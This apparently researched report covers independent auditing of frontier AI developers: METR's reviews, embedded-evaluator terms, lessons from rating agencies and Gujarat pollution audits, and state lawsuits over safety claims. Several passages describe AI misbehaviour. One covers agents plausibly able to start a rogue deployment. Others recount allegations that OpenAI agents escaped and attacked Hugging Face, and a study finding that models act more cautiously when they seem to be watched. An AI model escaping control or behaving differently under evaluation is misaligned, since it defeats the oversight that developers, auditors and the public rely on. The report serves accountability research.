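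Anthropic also revised its report after reading METR's draft review. METR then reviewed the revised version and dropped two significant criticisms and six minor ones. METR (2026) published both reviews and recommends the first, which covers the original report. If only the second had been published, readers would have seen a stronger argument without learning how much METR had contributed to it.

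METR (2026) reviewed the February chapter on automated research and found that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to show that the risk was very low, and that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the rating on that evidence alone, but it agreed with the rating because its own tests and the model's record since release suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research in key fields. A headline that reported only METR's agreement, or only its criticism of the evidence, would be accurate but could mislead readers.

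### One report on four companies

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, METR made its own assessment instead of reviewing a company's argument. It examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, then wrote the public report after each company had approved the non-public information it could disclose.

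METR asked whether the agents had the means to act harmfully, a motive to try, and an opportunity to succeed despite the safeguards. It concluded that they plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that could withstand serious efforts to shut it down. It expected the danger to grow within months. METR reached this conclusion itself rather than commenting on one supplied by a developer, and a company would have had little reason to volunteer it.

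The companies had no right to approve the final text. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and made only minor edits for accuracy or to add information. Some earlier agreements had required METR to submit reports for approval, so this was a gain in independence. The assessment also covered models that the companies used only internally, which reviewers of a public product would not see.

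METR acknowledged that any company could leave without public notice, for any reason, until it had approved the use of its non-public information. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company joined and then dropped out after seeing its private report. The four named companies stayed, but METR knew throughout that they could leave.

Companies could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR promised to tell readers about a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it admitted was a subjective judgement. Some details that supported its main claims were removed without a note. Those details would have strengthened METR's case, which makes their removal less worrying, but readers were still left with less to check.

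METR also said that its need for good relationships with the companies influenced its decisions. It was fairly reluctant to contest redactions, and in some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to our core assessment". Any careful researcher would drop a claim she can't defend, so these omissions distort the report only if METR held flattering claims to a lower standard. It is reasonable to suspect that it did, since it said relationships played a part.

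The decision not to invite comparisons between the companies probably hurt the public more, because METR was one of very few organisations that had inside access to four of them. But if METR had ranked them, the lowest-ranked company might not have returned for the next assessment, which METR tentatively planned for late 2026.

A commenter on the report thought that disclosing these limits might be its most important part, because the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That was broadly true in the spring, when companies took part voluntarily and could leave without consequences. By the autumn they had publicly promised to let evaluators in, so refusing had become more embarrassing.

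### The dispute over embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called on developers to slow down, arguing that AI was improving too fast for work on its risks to keep up (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). The first step of his plan was for every frontier developer to give independent evaluators permanent access like that of its own employees. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic committed to this step immediately, whatever other companies did, and promised evaluators the right to publish without its editorial control.

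The evaluators would have desks, passes and company computers, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). Anthropic could redact sensitive information but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Amodei compared the arrangement to banking, where supervisors work alongside a bank's staff. The comparison is imperfect because a bank can't choose its regulator. Infobae also observed that letting outsiders watch doesn't itself slow anything down, and that the parts of the plan that would do so depend on other companies and governments.

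The same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" (Anderson Morris, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI companies to slow down development*). Days later, OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence".

At the end of the month, President Trump and leading AI executives signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which included independent evaluation among its four safety measures. It was probably the document Trump had called a "constitution". UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI as signatories. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it contained nothing about how evaluators should work, according to Reuters. A company could therefore meet the evaluation measure with a short review by a sympathetic consultant.

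Evaluators tried to fill this gap with a public letter listing their minimum conditions: independent control of findings, broad access, and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI.

OpenAI dismissed some employees that autumn, and two of them linked their dismissals to contact with outside evaluators. The company denied this. It is unclear who is right, but the dispute matters for evaluators' access. Evaluators can rarely learn from documents why a manager ignored a warning, so they often have to ask staff. An employee who believes that talking to an evaluator could get her fired will say less, even if she is mistaken.

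In mid-October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had been seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said that, as of 5 October, both companies still wanted strict editorial control, more than three weeks after Amodei had promised the opposite. By 8 October, Anthropic appeared to have softened its position in some talks.

Both companies disputed this account. OpenAI said it didn't want approval rights over the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Anthropic said the description didn't fit all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. But it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators while the two sides got to know each other. This was only a partial denial, and it confirmed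 that Amodei's promise didn't yet apply to every evaluator. The sources were anonymous, but Reuters had also seen a contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

The companies said their main worry was that evaluators could carry trade secrets to a rival. This is reasonable, particularly when one organisation works with several competitors. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and staff discuss the most sensitive models only under code names, according to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026). Even so, attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its infrastructure, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive (METR's *Updates*).

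Some of the proposed precautions would also have made evaluation worse. One was to have employees watch the evaluators at work, which would have discouraged other staff from speaking frankly. Another would have stopped evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. If that rule covered whole organisations and not just individuals, METR could not easily have repeated its four-company assessment with embedded teams.

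Redaction is harder to settle because the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of risk. Details of how Opus 4.6's training differed from Opus 4.5's would help a competitor, but they also helped METR decide how far the older model's record applied to the new one. A rule that lets a company redact all its intellectual property would therefore remove some of the best evidence. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so.

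### Anthropic's October terms

On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and openness about any redactions or limits on access. Anthropic announced its terms the next day. Reuters reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings about its risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

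METR's right to object gives Anthropic a reason to redact sparingly, since readers will hear about a redaction that METR thinks is unjustified. They will still have to decide whom to believe, but they will know there is a disagreement, which readers of METR's earlier reports might never have learned. According to UA.News, Anthropic is also encouraging its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

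Press accounts differ on whether Anthropic withholds certain information from METR or only keeps it out of what METR publishes. Reuters describes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture as off limits to METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* instead lists customer data, privileged information and certain details of model architecture as subjects that Anthropic can redact. The difference matters because a fact that METR sees but cannot print can still affect its conclusion, and METR can warn readers that something is missing. Neither is possible if METR never sees the fact. Both accounts could be correct if they describe different material.

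These terms belong to the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing. The table compares them with METR's earlier arrangements.

| Arrangement | Could the company stop publication? | What could it redact? | Could the evaluator tell readers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report, March 2026 | Yes, by veto | Sensitive information | Yes, it could say that redactions had occurred |
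| *Frontier Risk Report*, May 2026 | No, but it could leave silently before approving any information | Any non-public information about itself | Yes, but METR did so only for redactions it thought highly relevant |
| Anthropic's first tier, October 2026 | Yes, the evaluator needs approval | Anything, in effect | Not stated |
| Anthropic's second tier | No | Specified information | Yes, and it can object publicly |
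| Anthropic's third tier (METR) | No | Narrowly defined categories | Yes, and it can object publicly |

METR's new access goes beyond AAL-2 in some respects, because its staff are inside the company and can follow events as they happen. It falls short of AAL-3, which would require authority to examine any system or decision. Anthropic also chose METR and wrote the terms, and no law described in these announcements would stop it from changing them. (METR accepts no money from AI companies, although it uses large numbers of free tokens from them for its research.)

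Some unfavourable findings reach the public under voluntary arrangements. On 22 October, for example, METR announced that a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring had found several new vulnerabilities.

Most of Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights than METR. Faculty, the Accenture business that Anthropic had named in September as its first embedded evaluator, was still at an early stage, and talks with Hugging Face were continuing. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the first tier and needs permission to publish. It is reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, which covers some of the claims the public is least able to check. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after the review. As long as SecureBio needs permission, a reader who sees a favourable review can't know whether an unfavourable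 one would have been published.

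## Can an audit become another form of reassurance?

An evaluator that can publish everything it finds may still reassure the public without having learned much about the risk. Michael Power, an accounting professor and former financial auditor, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that audits of an organisation's quality controls produce comfort more reliably than knowledge. By then Britain was auditing universities and other public services as well as company accounts. An auditor usually can't judge a surgeon's operations or a historian's research, so he checks whether the organisation has a system for controlling quality and whether the paperwork shows staff following it.

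### Checking the paperwork

Power also thought that audits change what they measure. Public bodies often have vague goals, so an auditor first has to decide what counts as doing well. An organisation's effectiveness is then "not so much verified as constructed around the audit process itself", in a passage quoted in Times Higher Education's *In checking, we trust* (1997). When the British government began grading university research, academics got credit for articles in prestigious journals but none for editing books or helping colleagues publish. A department could therefore raise its grade without doing better research. (The reviewer, Vernon Bogdanor, was an Oxford professor and had reasons of his own to dislike these audits.)

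An AI audit could go wrong in the same way. Suppose an auditor confirms that a developer has a written monitoring policy, a manager responsible for it and minutes of quarterly reviews. These documents could all be genuine even if the monitoring software misses 40% of harmful actions, and the auditor would discover the failure only by testing the software. Safety frameworks make checking only documents tempting, because each developer writes its own framework and an auditor can truthfully report full compliance with a weak one.

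Power's criticism is a little unfair to auditors who assess the risk of rare disasters. They can't inspect a catastrophe that hasn't happened, so they have to examine the controls meant to prevent it. But they can test those controls instead of reading about them.

Some researchers hope that mathematics can replace trust in auditors. With cryptographic methods, a developer might prove that a certain model got a certain score on a test without showing anyone the model. Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) argue in *Don't Trust the Process* that researchers rely on unexamined assumptions to turn a complicated governance problem into something a computer can check. Dishonest developers can exploit the differences between the original problem and what the computer checks. For example, a valid proof of a test score doesn't show that the test measures anything dangerous, so someone who hears that the developer's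 claim is "mathematically verified" may trust much more than the proof covers. *Don't Trust the Process* analyses the methods, not actual cases of abuse, so it warns about what a developer could do.

### When the audited company picks the auditor

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans into packages and sold them to investors, who relied on credit rating agencies such as Moody's to judge how safe each package was. The banks chose and paid the agencies. Scholl explains in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that if an agency's employee thought a package didn't deserve AAA, the top rating, the bank could go to a more compliant competitor. An agency that refused to give the top rating lost the fee at once, whereas the penalty for an inaccurate rating might come a decade later and was never large enough to threaten the firm. Many AAA packages turned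 out to be much riskier than their ratings implied.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two studies of rating agencies whose findings are hard to explain as honest mistakes, even though plenty of people misjudged the American housing market. One found that an agency's internal surveillance team judged complex loan packages more accurately than its business-oriented ratings team did. The other compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings of the same companies differed more when the first agency had more business at stake. Bond ratings also became less accurate when competition between agencies increased, according to research cited in *Noisy Certification in a Duopolistic Setting with Loss-Averse Buyers* (Shapiro and Vu, 2025).

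METR accepts no money from AI companies, but a developer that dislikes its findings can still invite a different auditor next time. AI customers also have less reason to want accurate audits than investors had to want accurate ratings. Investors lost money when a rating was wrong, while an AI customer loses little if a safeguard against biological weapons fails. Scholl thinks some customers may even prefer a lenient auditor, because it leaves the developer free to concentrate on features.

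A lenient audit is worth surprisingly little. In the earlier illustration, an honest test raised a listener's belief that a developer's safeguards were adequate from 50% to 75%. Suppose a lenient auditor passes 95% of adequate developers and 80% of inadequate ones. After a pass, the listener should put the chance that the safeguards are adequate at

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80) ≈ 54%.

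A failure would be much more informative, since it should lower the probability that the developer is adequate to 20%, but only one developer in eight would fail. If developers that failed could try a second, equally lenient auditor without disclosing the failure, 96% of the inadequate ones would end up with a pass (assuming the two auditors err independently). A published pass would then raise the probability that a developer is adequate by about one percentage point.

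People who mistook the lenient auditor for the strict one would be 75% confident when they should be 54%. They could easily make this mistake, because audit reports rarely include the number of bad companies the same auditor has passed.

### Why sellers might prefer inaccurate certificates

Sellers can gain from poor certification even if no certifier is trying to please a client. In Shapiro and Vu's laboratory experiment, two competing sellers each knew the quality of only their own product, and buyers knew the quality of neither. The sellers decided whether to pay for a certificate and whether to reveal the result, then set their prices. Depending on the session, certificates were accurate, sometimes wrong, or unavailable. Sellers made more profit when certificates were sometimes wrong than when they were accurate.

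Sellers can earn more from inaccurate certificates because errors can make similar products look different. If two products both have a quality of 90 and accurate certificates show this, buyers choose the cheaper one and the sellers undercut each other. If inaccurate certificates rate one at 95 and the other at 84, the first seller can charge more. The gain was modest when quality ranged from 50 to 100, but sizeable when it ranged only from 80 to 100, because the products were more alike and competition was more intense. Sellers also bought too many accurate certificates, but inaccurate ones earned them more even excluding the cost of certification.

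The result depends on how buyers think. In the paper's theory, accurate certificates are always more profitable if buyers care only about expected quality, but inaccurate ones can be more profitable if buyers particularly dislike being disappointed. AI customers also choose a model mainly for what it can do, so certified safety may have little effect on prices. The experiment is a reason not to assume that developers who ask for audits want accurate ones, but it doesn't show that they want inaccurate ones.

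### An audit reform that worked

The best evidence that auditing can be fixed comes from a two-year field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state had required factories with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the regulator. The rules looked strict, since auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports.

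Auditors and factories told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200–300. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to randomly divide 473 factories into two groups. One group kept the old system. The other got a new one with four changes:

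- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever they reported.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings best matched the repeat visits earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

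Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a reading met the legal standard. A suspicious number of readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract less attention than very low readings. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones doesn't fully explain the improvement.

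About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group than in the other group, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest factories. This matters more than the improvement in the reports, because the audits were meant to reduce pollution. The reduction probably depended on the regulator's willingness to punish. Gujarat's regulator could close a factory or cut off its electricity, and it reserved its harshest penalties for the worst polluters.

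The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show which of them mattered most. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Repeat visits do little if a factory can still reward a lenient auditor by rehiring it, and random assignment does little if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements. The researchers also raised the money for the central pool themselves, which left open who would fund a permanent system.

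The table suggests how each change might work for AI.

| Change in Gujarat | A version for AI | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | A public body decides which evaluator examines which developer | Few evaluators have the skills, and developers worry about those that also work with rivals |
| A flat fee from a central pool | Every developer pays into a fund, which pays the evaluators | Somebody has to set a fee high enough for a proper investigation |
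| Unannounced repeat visits | A second team repeats a sample of the tests | The second team needs the same access, and the model may have changed |
| Higher pay for accuracy | Evaluators earn a bonus for finding flaws that the public body has planted | Planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones |

Paying auditors for accuracy is the hardest part to copy. A second laboratory can check an auditor's reading of a chimney, but nobody can measure the true chance that a model will help someone make a biological weapon. Planting flaws for auditors to find would partly solve this, because whoever planted them knows the right answer. Duflo and colleagues mention a similar theoretical proposal, in which the person paying for monitoring secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it.

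### Should governments license private verifiers?

In 2026, American politicians took up the idea of private companies that would check AI developers under a government licence. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) makes the fullest case for it. Under the proposal, a government decides what outcome it wants, such as high confidence that attackers can't use a model to make biological weapons. It then licenses several private regulators that can show their methods achieve this. Developers must hire one but may switch.

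Hadfield and Clark think private regulators could attract the engineers and investment that governments can't. Officials might then supervise five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 AI companies. Each regulator would have to meet the outcomes the government sets to keep its licence, so regulators should compete only on cost and efficiency. Clark works for Anthropic, which would be one of the regulators' customers.

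Fathom, a non-profit that says it takes no corporate donations, promotes a form of auditing in which developers volunteer for checks by "independent verification organizations" and gain some legal protection in return. In *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance*, Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, and Gillian Hadfield warn that self-regulation can weaken support for binding rules by "creating the appearance of accountability without its substance". Their warning resembles Murray Edelman's argument about symbolic reassurance in politics.

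In an article about the summer's break-ins, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) say the public knows about these failures only because the companies chose to disclose them. That is slightly overstated, since Hugging Face and journalists made some of the incidents public first, but no outside institution had the job of looking for such incidents.

On 4 June 2026, a Republican and a Democrat in Congress published a draft law that names independent verification organisations, according to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. A later House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would license competing verifiers and hold verifiers and developers to the same standard, "adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk". Fathom welcomed the bill, and OpenAI supports it.

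Scholl believes such a market would repeat the failure of the rating agencies, which also had government approval. Verifiers would enforce the minimum the government required and compete to be quick and cheap, because a stricter one would lose its clients. Assigning verifiers at random would prevent this, but he says it would also destroy the competition that is supposed to make them improve their methods.

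Evidence from Gujarat supports the first half of his objection. Auditors there needed a licence and could lose it for lying, yet they often lied under the old system. Hadfield and Clark anticipate this danger and cite the rating agencies as an example. They blame weak government, which shielded the agencies from liability and didn't formally supervise them. They want officials to audit the private regulators' results, so their proposal depends on governments doing what Gujarat's regulator had not done before the experiment. They also accept that the proposal can't make up for a lack of political will.

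The second half of Scholl's objection is less convincing. Verifiers could compete for assignments instead of clients, with the most accurate getting more work or higher pay. Auditors in Gujarat wanted more of the randomly assigned work than was available. This system would still reward better methods, as long as somebody could measure accuracy.

Critics have proposed other ways to give the checker a stake in being right. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* would require developers to buy liability insurance, so that an insurer that underestimated the risk would lose money.

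### A standards body run by the industry

Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed setting up a body to test advanced models before release. The idea grew out of a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who wanted something like FINRA, the American stockbrokers' regulator. FINRA is private, but it oversees thousands of firms and answers to a government agency. Three developers that paid for their own testing body would have far more influence over it than any one broker has over FINRA. A government supervisor could limit that influence, but only if it had the staff to question the body's technical judgements.

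The body would also need some power over its members. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a non-profit, told Rubio-Licht that outside evaluations can end up as "a checkbox exercise" unless developers have to fix what the testers find. Elon Musk suggested that rival developers, including some in China, test each other's models. Rivals would be keener than friendly auditors to find faults, but they might also exaggerate those faults or agree to go easy on each other.

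### Who checks the auditors?

Power made fun of excessive checking with a story about four people loading trucks. They worry that one of them will slack off, so they hire a fifth person to watch, which raises the problem of who watches the fifth.

In 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed and its accountants were discredited, the US Congress put the auditors of public companies under a private non-profit overseer. The overseer decides who may audit these companies, investigates complaints and sets fines. Three former heads of the financial regulator also testified in favour of making companies change audit firms regularly, but Congress did not require it.

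Even an overseer with strong legal powers may hesitate to use them. Scholl points out that the accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed, received a fine of just $745,000, and that governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few are left. AI would have the same problem sooner. If only two organisations could test a frontier model properly, a regulator could hardly revoke either one's licence. Hadfield and Clark also worry that there may be too few developers to support several competing regulators.

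Gujarat found a fairly cheap way to check auditors' work. Engineering colleges repeated only a fifth of the readings, and because they could never audit those factories themselves, they had no reason to please the factories as future clients. An AI overseer could similarly use university or government scientists who never work for developers. It would still have to trust those scientists, but they would have much less reason to be lenient.

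### Can six people audit a frontier laboratory?

After Anthropic gave six METR employees roughly the same access as its own risk teams, Global Security Mag collected reactions from the security industry. John Strand, who owns a security firm, called it the best news he had seen all week. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs wrote, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He said large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, while METR's staff would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. He still preferred six people to none and called the arrangement a pilot.

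Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team. He argues in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. But he fears that auditors who have desks at the company and go to staff drinks will make friends and find it harder to criticise. The access auditors need can therefore make them less independent. Rotating them would help, but it would require more of the few people who can do the work.

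Models may also behave differently for auditors, a problem that a larger team wouldn't solve. Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, gave models the same task but varied who the user appeared to be. Models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to be an AI company's employee. The effects were small on average, but newer models' written reasoning no longer shows that they have recognised the user, so auditors have fewer ways to notice.

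Money doesn't seem to be the main constraint. Miles Brundage and colleagues estimated that a basic audit would cost at most $600,000, which a frontier developer could easily afford. Money from outside the industry is harder to find. Brundage's institute, AVERI, which campaigns for independent audits, had raised $7.5 million by January 2026 and wanted $13 million to cover 14 staff, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Its donors include employees of leading AI companies and an AI insurance firm. Brundage presents the employees' donations as a sign that insiders want more accountability, and he may be right. Demand for auditors could rise quickly, since some read the European Union's AI rules as requiring something close to independent audits (Fortune, 2026).

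Krell is right if "audit" means confirming that nothing serious is wrong anywhere in the company. Suppose three internal incident reports describe serious failures and six people have time to read a random 5% of all reports. They have about a 14% chance of seeing at least one of the three. Reading 20% would raise that to only 49%. Repeating 20% of the readings was enough in Gujarat because auditors there lied often and expected to be caught. But the threat of inspection can't deter a mistake, and the sample could easily miss a single one that nobody in the company has noticed, like Anthropic's missing filters.

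A small team can do much more if it chooses one important claim and tries to disprove it. In October 2026, METR reported a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring that found several weaknesses without covering the rest of the company. But a headline about "independent auditors inside Anthropic" may lead readers to think the auditors are checking everything. METR could make that less likely by publishing, with each set of findings, a list of what its six people didn't have time to examine.

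## What does a false safety claim cost a developer?

An outside evaluator usually sees only what a developer agrees to show it, but a court or regulator can order the developer to hand over documents. Officials can then compare a public safety claim with what the company knew at the time, and seek a penalty if the two conflict. The public still can't check the claim, but it has somewhat more reason to believe it if officials have a fair chance of catching a lie and the penalty costs the company more than it gained by lying.

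Several American states tried this against OpenAI in 2026. As of early December, no court appears to have ruled on their accusations.

### The states' lawsuits

On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), they mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims while its products were harming people. The states say ChatGPT has given dangerous medical advice, encouraged delusions and helped people plan suicide or violence. Florida had brought a similar case in June, and Texas followed on 23 October.

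One of the eight attorneys general is a Democrat and the rest are Republicans, which makes the suits hard to dismiss as partisan. But the suits aren't eight independent assessments of the evidence, because the states share the same lawyers and their complaints contain long identical passages.

The suits rely mainly on consumer-protection laws, which forbid businesses to deceive their customers. Under many such laws, a state doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone, only that what it said or left out was likely to mislead, so a developer that sincerely believed its product was safe could still lose. Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI* quotes Idaho's argument that OpenAI profited from its image as "a responsible actor" because it made people rely on ChatGPT more, which brought in data, subscribers and advertising.

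OpenAI answered that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and keeps improving them, and that outside experts review its policies and the chatbot's behaviour. It wants rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI*, an Associated Press report carried by Arab News, notes that all the incidents in the complaints may predate August, when OpenAI introduced a version for teenagers with stronger safeguards. If so, a judge might see less need to order changes to the product, but a later improvement can't make an earlier claim true. Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, says some of the new protections don't work as intended, though OpenAI disputes how the group tested them.

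Arkansas is suing OpenAI for fines of $10,000 per violation and a pause on testing advanced models (Stan, 2026, *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*). If a court counted each of 200,000 misled users as a separate violation, the maximum fine would be $2 billion, though courts have discretion over both the count and the amount.

Court orders might harm OpenAI more than fines would. The eight states want to stop OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it shows that the models are aligned with human values, according to Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*. Texas wants a court-approved independent evaluator to review and approve every new model before Texans can use it (IBTimes UK's *Texas AG Accuses OpenAI of Failing to Protect Children*). The evaluator could then block a release, which even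 METR cannot do under its new arrangement with Anthropic. Texas also wants the court to hold Sam Altman personally liable for his alleged part in misleading statements.

On 4 December, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) still described the eight states' claims as allegations.

### What a subpoena can bring out

California's case, over the July attack on Hugging Face, is the clearest example of how officials can test a safety claim. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in August and served a subpoena, a legally binding demand for evidence, in late September (California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026)). He sued on 16 November.

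OpenAI told the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure, isolated environments. California Attorney General Bonta calls these assurances misleading in his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. He alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had already escaped, and that it broke its own internal policies. The state makes its allegations on "information and belief", which means it thinks they are true but hasn't yet proved them.

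Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. He also says the company recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In October, OpenAI had said that its review found nothing close to the July incident. Both statements could be true if most of these cases were minor, but Bonta says some of the other incidents were similar attacks, including one on foreign government databases of health information. Anyone trying to determine who is right would need the underlying records.

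OpenAI says it has cooperated constructively and published detailed reports. Its spokesperson objects that California's suit singles out one company for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

If the case goes ahead, the state will be able to demand internal emails and question employees under oath. The public may see very little of this evidence, because judges can seal trade secrets and the two sides can settle before a verdict. In August Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and add child-safety measures to settle a trial over teenage social media addiction, but a settlement isn't a finding that the company's statements were false.

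### Sales talk and statements of fact

American courts generally don't punish "puffery", meaning boasts so vague that no reasonable customer would rely on them. In 2000 a federal appeals court decided that Papa John's slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was puffery when it stood alone. It became misleading when the company used it alongside specific comparisons of its sauce and dough with Pizza Hut's. (Papa John's still won, because Pizza Hut hadn't proved that the comparisons influenced anyone's choice of pizza.)

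Some of OpenAI's statements look like that slogan. Florida's lawyers open their complaint with a screenshot from ChatGPT's parental-control policy that reads "Built with safety in mind", and reply, "Not so" (Florida Phoenix's *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit* (2026)). The policy's sentence would be very hard to disprove, because OpenAI could have had safety in mind and still built an unsafe product. The eight states also object to messaging that called ChatGPT "safe by default", according to Savage Minds' *Defective Products*.

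In its complaint, quoted in FOX 10 Phoenix's *Arizona sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety concerns and consumer fraud*, Arizona says ChatGPT's 13+ rating in Apple's App Store signals to parents that sexual content, violence and drug references are infrequent. That claim is specific enough for a court to compare with what teenagers actually see. The table shows what evidence might prove several of the disputed statements false.

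| Statement | Who challenges it | What might prove it false |
|---|---|---|
| "Built with safety in mind" | Florida | Perhaps nothing short of evidence that OpenAI ignored safety |
| "Safe by default" | The eight states | Failures under ordinary settings, if the court can decide how many failures are too many |
| The 13+ app rating | Arizona and other states | Records showing that teenagers often saw the content the rating calls infrequent |
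| A pledge to devote more computing power to safety research | The eight states | Records of how OpenAI used its computers |
| Assurances about monitoring and secure test environments | California | Logs, alerts and staff warnings from before the July attack |

Calling a claim an opinion doesn't always protect a company from liability. In *Omnicare*, a 2015 case about investors, the US Supreme Court said an opinion can mislead if the speaker leaves out important facts about its basis. The court's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful but has never consulted a lawyer. By similar reasoning, a developer that says "we believe the risk is very low" could mislead readers if it hasn't run the tests they would expect behind such a statement. The ruling doesn't govern state consumer law, but it will matter more to OpenAI and Anthropic if they list their shares, because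 investors could then sue over what the companies tell them.

### California's SB 53

SB 53, the California law that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, took effect on 1 January 2026. It prohibits frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks.

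*California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The harm must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The rule therefore covers many of the claims the public is least able to check, but not most claims about whether a chatbot is suitable for teenagers.

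Legislators softened the bill before passing it. According to a California State Assembly analysis, they added an exemption for statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Anthropic's "very low" risk rating from February 2026 shows how the exemption might work. The company didn't know about its missing filters, so it seems to have acted in good faith. It is harder to say whether it was reasonable not to check them first.

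The $1 million limit applies to each violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The limit is about 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. At Arkansas's $10,000 per violation, 100 violations would add up to the same amount. A consumer product can have millions of users, but a false sentence in a risk report might count as only one violation.

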